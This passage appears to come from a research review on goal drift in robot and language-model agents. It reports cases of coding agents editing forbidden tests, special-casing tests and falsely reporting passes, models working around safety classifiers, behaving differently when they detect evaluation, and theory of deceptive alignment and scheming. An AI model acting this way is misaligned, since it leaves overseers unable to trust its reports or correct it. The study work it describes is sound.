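The two-path result is weaker evidence of drift than it might seem, because the agent gave up nothing by taking the path with the key. A preference that only breaks ties doesn't compete with the assigned goal. An agent with no preference would collect the key about half the time, but the best baseline is how often this agent takes the same path when there is no key on it. The agent succeeded in about four fewer runs per hundred with the key, a difference that could easily be chance.

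Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games, and that it doesn't consistently suppress this association when the task makes the key useless. If so, the model is drawn towards a frequent means to a goal. But they assumed this frequency without measuring it. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent's instructions made the key seem important by explaining what the symbols for the key and the door meant. Renaming the key after an object that doesn't usually matter in games, such as "spoon", and leaving everything else unchanged would help separate the two explanations.

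### What the network encoded about the maze

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The probes classified each cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor, or outside the maze. On 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe classified 39.1% of cells correctly, and a small neural network classified 75.7% correctly. The network's predicted goal position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes. The model therefore seems to encode a blurry map with the goal in roughly the right place.

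After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of reading this map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of predicting the agent's next move from the activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers suggest that many of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of commitment to the goal. This is plausible, but the reconstructed maps include the probe's mistakes as well as the model's. The agent's moves still fit the real maze slightly better, with 86.9% optimal there compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed map.

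None of this explains the detours to the key. The probes had no category for keys, so they couldn't show whether the network represented the key as a second target. The agent also may not have used the information that the probes read. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the goal or the agent in a different place, the agent's choices changed only if the researchers edited every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

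### When the specification and the tests disagree

In coding agents, passing automated tests is a more obvious candidate for a default target, because developers often use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. A program that meets its written specification will normally pass the tests, so training rarely distinguishes between the two goals, much as the coin was always at the right-hand end of CoinRun's training levels.

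Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, separated them deliberately. They took short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

- A "one-off" change alters a single expected answer. For example, a function that should count two numbers in a range now has to return three.
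- A "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they had instructions not to modify them and to put the specification first. An agent could pass only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the "cheating rate". They also removed SWE-bench tasks that the original solution or an empty one could still pass.

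GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Its methods included editing the tests, writing code that recognized a particular test, and creating a value that counted as equal to any text. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

Some passes may not have been deliberate choices to follow the tests over the specification. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace some outdated settings in a database tool, but it made the tool prefer the outdated ones, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues note that the model may have invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

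### How much explicit instructions help

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When the prompt asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. That prompt asked for two incompatible things, so the cheating wasn't clear disobedience. But the rate was also above 85% when the prompt mentioned only the specification and told the agent not to modify the tests.

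The strictest prompt told agents that found a flawed test to stop and explain the problem, and not to shape their code to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. GPT-5 seems to default to passing the tests when the user hasn't said how to resolve a conflict, and a clear instruction almost eliminated this behavior. A clear instruction was much less effective for the robots that kept fetching the usual object.

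Strict instructions reduced cheating less on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Moving from a looser prompt to the strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

The agents may have cheated partly because they had no proper way to stop. The strict prompt told them to stop, but the test setup kept returning failed submissions and letting them try again. When Zhong and colleagues gave them a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the attempt immediately, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The robots that moved even without a task had a similar problem, because their training included no examples of waiting.

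The agents in these tests were probably drawn towards a goal that training had frequently rewarded, but the researchers didn't measure how frequently. Agents generally cheated more when they had more tools, and the researchers suspect this is because the models had mostly trained with tools. Recent context also contributed. When agents could submit several times, with feedback on each failure, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

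### Newer coding agents

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a practical consequence of a conflict between specification and tests. An agent asked to add a defence against a type of attack on user sessions removed the line of code that provided the defence, then reported that all tests passed.

Tests that agree with the specification can still mislead agents if they cover too little of it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for weaker models. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program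 size.

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as evidence that the agent gamed the tests. That seems too strong, because an agent that sincerely tries to build an operating system may still fail to make its parts work together. A lack of skill would explain the link with weaker models at least as well. A clearer case of gaming is the agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. Even there, the experiment encouraged agents to focus on the tests, since the visible score was their stated target and some search methods used it to choose which version of the program to develop further.

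Anthropic's results suggest that newer models take such shortcuts less often, though not rarely. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarizes the figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: normal / warned | Claude Mythos Preview: normal / warned |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 45.0% / 37.5% | 37.5% / 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | 24.0% / 31.6% | 13.3% / 3.8% |

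"Warned" means the prompt discouraged such shortcuts. When warned, Mythos Preview took fewer shortcuts on both kinds of task, but Opus 4.6 took more on the computer-use tasks. These tests differ from ImpossibleBench, so their rates can't show how much models have improved since GPT-5.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. The company's monitoring still found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursue a goal of its own.

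Low rates in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, however. The forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a programming environment with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

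If Fable 5.2 can also recognize unannounced tests, its measured rates may be too low. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, in a way that affected its choices, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic hasn't shown how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

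### Familiar puzzles with altered conditions

The closest parallel to the robots' default target may be a model that answers a well-known puzzle when the user has asked a different one. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and gave the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that as a typo.

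The researchers collected 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems, and compared models with and without long reasoning. They used another language model to judge whether each attempt had understood the altered conditions, then calculated how often the attempts that had understood them reached the right answer. These are the results for four models that can run in either mode, where AIME is a mathematics competition for school students:

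| Model | Puzzles: without / with reasoning | Altered AIME problems: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.30% / 38.28% | 45.14% / 33.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.16% / 38.49% | 46.17% / 24.10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.97% / 65.88% | 57.80% / 57.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.09% / 69.44% | 58.64% / 50.45% |

Each row compares two modes of the same model, so a puzzle's frequency in training can't by itself explain the difference. Reasoning seems to have given the models more opportunities to switch to the familiar solution, at least in the Qwen models. The effect was small or absent in several other cases.

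Greater difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the lower success rate on altered problems, according to a further experiment with Qwen3-32B. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Its success rate on the original AIME problems fell from 72.79% to 28.68%, as you would expect if longer reasoning helps with difficult maths. On the altered problems, it rose from 29.60% to 51.47%, so the extra reasoning had been making its answers worse.

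To track how this happens, Jang, Kim and colleagues compared each of the p paragraphs in a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and the altered problem:

S = (1/p) Σ 1[ cos(r_i, r_orig) > cos(r_i, r_mod) ]

S is the share of paragraphs r_i that resemble the original solution more than the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed while S was below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the reasoning grew more similar to the original solution as it went on. A model can apparently consider the familiar solution and still recover, as long as it doesn't spend too long on it.

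Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the conditions as written raised its success rate on the altered AIME problems from 29.60% to between 36.03% and 42.65%, depending on the wording. This improvement was smaller than the one from cutting the reasoning short.

The model here drifts mainly towards a frequent goal, since it solves the usual problem instead of the one it was given. The evidence that these problems were frequent in the training data is that they are famous, and nobody counted them. The researchers also say they can't tell which part of reinforcement learning makes reasoning models more rigid. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

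A model can also stick to an answer that isn't familiar from training. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models reasoning problems in stages, with new facts that sometimes changed the correct answer. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its original answer in 43.3% of the cases where it should have changed it, compared with only 5.1% on another type. Here the pull comes from recent context, because the model's first answer was already in the conversation.

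### Goals that slip during long tasks

Recent context matters more for agents that work for a long time, because their own past actions fill the input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's input, set a goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news stories and emails that favored the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it.

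The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent with a run without such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and the prompt stated it without special emphasis, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions.

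If agents were simply pulled towards familiar goals, the opposite should have happened. Investment funds usually aim for profit, so agents should have drifted towards profit more easily than away from it. The models may have been trained to prefer protecting the environment, or the messages about emissions may have been more persuasive. Arike and colleagues didn't measure how often either goal had appeared in training.

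Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, or the reverse. With this addition, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

In another version, the agents had to pursue the opposite goal for a while before returning to their main one. The longer they pursued it, the more they drifted afterwards. The researchers link this to the agents becoming more likely to continue patterns as the context gets longer.

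Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave them the 30-step history of the older GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, as if it were their own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

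This is good evidence for a pull from recent context, because the system prompt and the model stayed the same and only the history changed. The length of the history also mattered in a test where GPT-4o mini spent either 16 or 32 steps on a temporary goal, then ten more steps after it should have returned to the main one, before another model took over. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently recovered completely after the 16-step phase, but only GPT-5.1 did after the 32-step phase. The known frequency of the competing behaviour is its frequency in the agent's context, not in its training.

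Much of this remaining drift came from models failing to undo past actions. Most models correctly put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Unclear instructions may explain some of it. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5 mini's adherence went from incomplete to perfect, though most other models improved little or not at all.

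An agent's own history can have the same effect. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. Reasoning helped Sonnet notice the changed instruction, although it had made several models worse at altered puzzles. This may be because reasoning gives a model time both to reread its instructions and to elaborate on a familiar solution, and the task determines which matters more.

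These results may depend on the setting, because an inherited history had a quite different effect when the agents decided the order in which a hospital's emergency patients saw a doctor.

### When the code argues against the instructions

Trained preferences and recent context can also push in the same direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming jobs in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule told the agents to use saved login information for speed instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers also tested the reverse, a rule that favoured security with comments that favoured speed.

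GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule more often as the jobs went on, and by the ninth job it did so in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift away from the security rule. When comments argued for privacy against a rule to export full user records, it went from never breaking that rule to breaking it almost always. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

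Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values that the models learned in training. This seems likely, since the order of the jobs was random and the comments alone had far less effect in the opposite direction. But the researchers inferred these values from the agents' behaviour and didn't measure how often training had rewarded secure or private code.

Some of the violations may also have been attempts to follow newer instructions. One of the strongest comments was a "mandatory" privacy notice that cited a legal department warning about fines and set new rules with immediate effect. An employee who found such a notice might reasonably follow it over an older rule, or at least ask which one applied. Repeating the test with comments that contain only arguments, and with choices unrelated to safety (such as readable versus fast code), would show how much of the drift comes from trained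 preferences and how much from the comments' apparent authority.

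## Instruction tracking, habit or fixed objective

When an agent goes to its default target instead of the one the user specified, knowing why helps predict what it will do elsewhere. A habit should break down once the scene changes enough, whereas an agent with its own aim should find another way to achieve it. The robot experiments fit habits and weak instructions much better than an independent aim, though the swap studies left out the most informative test.

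### Four hypotheses and what they predict

An agent that drifts could be any of these:

- An instruction tracker that makes errors. The instruction determines its target, and its mistakes come from misread words, poor vision or clumsy movement.
- A collection of scene-cued habits. A familiar scene sets off a practised movement, whatever the user has asked for.
- An agent with a fixed objective. It heads for the same target by whatever means are available. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines having a goal in a similar way, as a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal.
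- A mixture, in which a learned preference competes with the instruction and the stronger of the two usually wins.

The mixture can be written as a formula like the one that described the maze agents' rankings. If the agent has to choose between objects A and B, then

P(A) = σ( b_A − b_B + w(m_A − m_B) )

Here b is the learned preference for an object, m is 1 if the instruction names that object and 0 otherwise, and w is the strength of the instruction. An agent with a very large w is an instruction tracker. If w is zero, the agent always follows its preferences, which may be the same everywhere (as with a fixed objective) or differ from scene to scene (as with habits).

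This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers who choose b and w after seeing the results can fit almost any pattern of choices. A fair test, which the swap studies didn't run, would estimate b from trials with no instruction and w from scenes where both objects were equally common in training, then use them to predict the agent's choices after an instruction swap.

The formula can still help interpret their results. With the same 20:1:1 skew in its training data, π0.5 reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials (odds of 19:1) but for the correct outer cup in only five of 20 (odds of 1:3). If the skew produced equally strong preferences in both cases, the word "Sprite" or "Fanta" must have shifted the odds about 57 times as much as "left" or "right" did.

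The hypotheses make different predictions when the test changes. In every row below except the second, the user asks for something other than the default target.

| Change to the test | Tracker with errors | Scene-cued habit | Fixed objective | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the instruction | Mostly the requested target | The usual movement | The default target | Either target, depending on which pull is stronger |
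| Blank the instruction | No clear prediction | The usual movement | The default target | The default target, more often than after a swap |
| Remove the default target | The requested target, about as often as before | The usual movement, towards an empty spot | A search for the missing target | The requested target, more often than before |
| Move the default target | The requested target | The usual movement, towards the old spot | The default target in its new place | Either target, wherever it is now |
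| Block the usual route | Another route to the requested target | The usual movement, into the obstacle | Another route to the default target | Another route to whichever target wins |

Blanking the instruction is the weakest of these tests, because a robot that does the usual task when it has no instruction may still follow instructions correctly when it gets them.

Psychologists test for habits in animals and people with a related method called devaluation. They make an outcome less desirable, for example by letting an animal eat its fill of a food, and check whether the subject keeps working for it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes habits as relatively insensitive to the value of the goal. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to tell it that the usual outcome is unwanted. When Grant and colleagues put "do not"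 in front of the instruction, π0.5 still nearly always completed the task. That looks like a habit, although the policy may not understand negation.

### What the tests favour so far

The swap results are evidence against the simplest kind of fixed objective. In LIBERO's Object suite, each scene had its own default target, so the policies weren't pursuing the same object everywhere. OpenVLA-OFT also followed swapped instructions on the Goal suite, which an agent with a fixed objective wouldn't do. Saying that the robot's real objective is "do the usual task for this scene" is just another way of describing a set of habits, unless the robot can also find new ways to do that task.

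In most tests that moved or removed objects, the robots did not adapt. The *LIBERO-PRO* robot closed its gripper on empty space where the salad dressing used to be, and most of Zhang and colleagues' models went to an object's old position after it had moved. A robot with a fixed objective would have gone to the new position if it could find the object.

Pure habit doesn't explain all of the results. Fang and colleagues' robots touched the requested object much more often when the usual one was removed, and π0.5's grasps shifted partly towards the requested object when the instruction changed. A mixture of habit and instruction tracking fits π0.5 best, while OpenVLA-OFT seems closer to pure habit in scenes where it was trained on only one task.

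The maze agents look more like agents with preferences. Brown and Young's rankings held up across mazes with random walls, so the agents can't have been repeating a memorized route. The CoinRun agents also got past new arrangements of obstacles on their way to the right-hand end. These results are good evidence for a stable b, but they contain no information about w because none of the agents received an instruction.

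An unintended preference can also be partial. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and each shield protected it from one attack. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes, but it still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place its behaviour in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and "always prefer shields".

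Another example from Shah and colleagues shows how easily a habit can be mistaken for a goal. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it had to request two unknown values before working out a sum. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving an answer. They describe its unintended goal as asking the user at least one question, but it may equally have been continuing the pattern of the examples. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour here. Penalising questions, or giving the model another way to get the same information, could help distinguish between them.

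Coding agents come closest to pursuing one goal by different means. GPT-5 found several ways to pass impossible tests, but a strict instruction to stop almost eliminated this behavior on the smaller tasks. A fixed objective should have persisted despite that instruction, so the behavior looks like the result of a mixture of influences, in which a clear instruction can be very strong. The useless key in the grid maze had even less influence on its agent.

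None of the robot swap studies blocked the usual route, although doing so would most clearly separate habit from a fixed objective. Researchers could put a low barrier between the gripper and the usual object, then ask for a different object. An arm acting out of habit should run into the barrier, while one with a fixed objective should go around it to the usual object. Researchers would also need to ask for the usual object with the barrier in place, to check that the arm can get around it.

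### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Formal measures can make some of these predictions more precise. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, assume that it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a proposed goal with random guessing. For a single choice among n options, it is

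MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β(d | s) is proportional to e^(β·U(d, s)). U(d, s) is how well option d is expected to achieve the goal in situation s, and β sets how strongly the imagined agent favours better options. Choosing the best β means that a competent agent and a clumsy one can both count as pursuing the goal.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 on average, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as goal-directed too.

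MacDermott and colleagues point out that for an agent that takes instructions, the instruction has to be one of the variables that the goal can depend on. The cup-and-bowl table shows why. Suppose the user asks for each object half the time. The third agent below starts with 19:1 odds in favour of the cup, and each word shifts the odds tenfold towards the object it names. These are the MEG scores for three proposed goals:

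| Agent | "Get the cup" | "Get the named object" | Weighted sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cup | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always takes the named object | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Skewed towards the cup, but responds to words | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

"Get the cup" predicts the third agent's behaviour better than "get the named object", although every word influences its choice. The weighted sum predicts it best, but the comparison is unfair because the weighted sum includes the other two goals as special cases and can never score below them. MacDermott and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which the set of goals is so flexible that any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

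The measure also can't distinguish a habit from a fixed objective in a single scene, since an agent with either would take the cup every time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes, while a spurious one would fit only the original situation. Moving the cup or blocking the way to it would be such a change. They leave the idea to future work.

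In another experiment, scores for the actual goal fell when that goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. This is another reason to allow for chance contacts in removal tests.

Everitt and colleagues address a different problem, which is that failing at a task may reflect a lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that an agent actually uses:

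GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Fang and colleagues' removal test gives a rough way to apply this to robots. We can define a policy's full ability as the rate at which it touched the requested object after the usual one was removed, and assume a random policy would score zero, which ignores lucky contacts. GD was then 0.76 for π0, 0.57 for π0.5 and 0.21 for OpenVLA-OFT.

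An agent can score low without pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most models could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. They often took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the lesson still applies to robots. Evidence that a robot underuses its ability to fetch the requested object doesn't prove that it prefers another.

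Persistence can also mislead, by making a habit look like determination. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of repeated measurements as a sign of commitment, but language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

### Hidden from testers, or concealed by the agent

People sometimes call an unintended goal "hidden", which can mean two different things. Training and standard tests may never have created a situation that would reveal the goal, or the agent may conceal it by behaving well while it expects testing or further training.

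In the robot experiments, the arm's default targets were not apparent until researchers changed the instruction and the arm repeatedly reached for the wrong object.

Concealing an objective requires much more of an agent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with an agent on a grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can change the agent only after the first and second episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

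"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which an agent pursues the training objective only to avoid being modified. The agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, have some model of what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end. The instruction-swap experiments contain no evidence that any robot policy met these conditions.

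Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes misgeneralized goals from scheming using the example of an agent rewarded in training for collecting gold coins. If the agent has learned to want anything gold, it will go for gold cupcakes when they are easier to get. This is a misgeneralized goal but not scheming, which would mean collecting the coins as part of a strategy to gain power later.

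An instruction swap is therefore a good test for tendencies that haven't been exposed, but it is poor at finding concealed ones, because an agent that was hiding its objective and detected the test would fetch the requested object. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as one reason to examine an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. Some newer language models behave differently when they detect a test, but that alone doesn't show that they have an objective to protect.

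### Whether goals are real structures inside a network

Researchers also disagree about whether "the agent's goal" refers to something inside the network or is only a convenient description of its behaviour. The drift experiments are relevant to this dispute but don't conclusively support either view.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. When training produces an optimizer, they call its internal objective the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

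By these definitions, instruction swaps measure only behavioural objectives. A robot arm that keeps taking the middle cup might be comparing plans by how close they bring it to that cup, or it might be responding to a familiar image with a familiar movement, without comparing any plans.

An argument from drift to real inner goals would go something like this:

1. When the user asks for something else, the agent skilfully reaches its default target.
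2. To do this, the network must represent that target in a way that steers its behaviour.
3. This representation works as an objective, so the agent would pursue the target by other means if the usual ones failed.
4. A more capable agent would have more of those means.

The experiments support the first premise in scenes with one familiar task. Ji and colleagues' work partly supports the second, since they could redirect OpenWAM by moving the usual object's mark onto the requested object.

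The third premise is the weakest. A mark that draws the arm towards an object in a familiar scene won't necessarily make it look for that object elsewhere or get around a barrier to reach it. When researchers tested robots with moved objects, most lacked even the simplest form of this flexibility.

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, gives a reason to expect that flexibility to come with competence. He uses "wants" in a behaviourist sense that makes no claims about internal structure. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. The robot that closed its gripper on empty space doesn't meet this standard either.

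Soares then argues that long, difficult tasks keep producing surprises, so an agent can succeed at them only by repeatedly correcting its course towards some target. He adds, with less argument, that this target need not be the one that people trained the agent on or asked for. The drift experiments support this second claim, since agents do go to targets that nobody requested. They barely test his main claim, because few of them involved long tasks. The robots' rigidity is compatible with the main claim, because he would expect systems that are poor at long, difficult tasks to show little wanting.

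In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that a system might be good at finding ways to achieve X simply because someone asked it for X. He asks whether it would still want the same thing if asked about Y, which is an instruction swap. Christiano argues that if a new prompt changes what the system pursues, people can control what it wants, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people not having that control. In another comment, he accepts that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thinks Soares overstates the connection between wanting things and doing long tasks.

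Christiano's question is about systems that are good at working out how to achieve a given goal. A policy that has practised one task in a scene hasn't shown that ability, so the robots that failed their swaps may not count against his picture, even though a new instruction didn't redirect them. They may have failed because the instruction never gained much influence over their behaviour, rather than because they had a competing want.

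The opposing view comes from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They reject "goal realism", the idea that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. They prefer "goal reductionism", according to which a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may then find it useful to summarize them as a goal. Applied to drifting agents, their argument has roughly these steps:

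1. Training shapes behaviour in particular contexts.
2. Attributing a goal is a way of summarizing that behaviour.
3. A separate "goal slot", whose contents a general planner would pursue, is expensive to learn, because the network has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current task.
4. We therefore shouldn't assume that an agent which drifts in one context has a single goal that it would pursue in all contexts.

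The defaults differ from scene to scene, which fits the first step well. Brown and Young's rankings challenge a careless version of the second step, because a summary that correctly predicts new choices captures something stable about the agent. But a reductionist can accept that, since a stable pattern doesn't require a separate inner goal.

The third step is especially interesting for goal-conditioned agents, because their designers build in a slot for the goal and train the network to use it. When Grant and colleagues wrote a goal into π0.5's activations, it did the chosen task in most trials, which suggests something like a working slot. But π0.5 completed only 30% of trials when Hou and Zhao asked for new tasks in those same scenes, so the rest of the network doesn't seem to be a general planner that can pursue any goal in the slot.

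The fourth step doesn't make drift harmless, because an agent can reliably do the wrong thing without having an inner objective to do so. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it's an open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations. Instruction swaps measure this, and agents often do the usual task instead of the one they were given.

They also argue that even an explicit inner objective might not describe how a system behaves overall. In their example, a hospital planner generates several operation plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The classifier's score acts like new evidence that updates the language model's prior over plans. The instruction works similarly in the cup-and-bowl example, where it shifts the odds but the vision-only prior still largely determines the outcome.

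Their essay mainly argues against the "counting argument" for scheming, which holds that many more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would imply that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on new examples, which they mostly don't. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a backup argument, so the reply to the counting argument doesn't depend on it.

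Evidence of drift partly supports both sides. Researchers can often predict an agent's unintended target from its frequency, its salience or the agent's earlier goals, so agents don't seem to pick these targets at random from all the goals compatible with training. That counts against treating all possible goals as equally likely, but it also means that training can systematically favour the wrong goal. A commenter on the essay finds it encouraging that the CoinRun agents needed so few contrary levels, though some of the maze agents needed a larger share.

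Carlsmith takes a position between the two views by distinguishing "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system would keep its planning ability if its goal were replaced. In a messy one, goals, skills and beliefs are tangled together in heuristics. He also calls a system "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for its rigid routines, if its apparent purpose disappears when its inputs change slightly. He treats this as a matter of degree and suspects humans are somewhere in the middle.

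Carlsmith's account explains why narrow training might produce habits. A bond trader with well-practised rules of thumb may do better than one who reasons about every trade, but those rules could fail in another market. Likewise, a robot that practises ten scenes can do well with ten movements. Most fine-tuned VLAs seem to be towards the sphex-ish end of the spectrum, with the maze agents somewhat further from it. Carlsmith also considers it a serious possibility that classifying AIs by their goals is a mistake, because some systems' behaviour in new situations may not point in any consistent direction.

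### The objective "do what the instruction says"

Someone might object that the distinction between instruction tracking and a fixed objective is only a matter of wording. A perfectly obedient agent also has a fixed objective, which is to do what the instruction says, and that objective stays the same whether the agent is told to fetch a cup or a bowl.

We can describe both kinds of agent with a utility function U(o, g), where o is the outcome and g is the instruction. For an agent fixed on the cup, U is highest when o is the cup, whatever g is. For an obedient agent, U is highest when o matches g. Both functions stay constant, but they predict different outcomes when the user asks for the bowl. "Fixed objective" is therefore useful only if it means an objective whose preferred outcome doesn't depend on the instruction.

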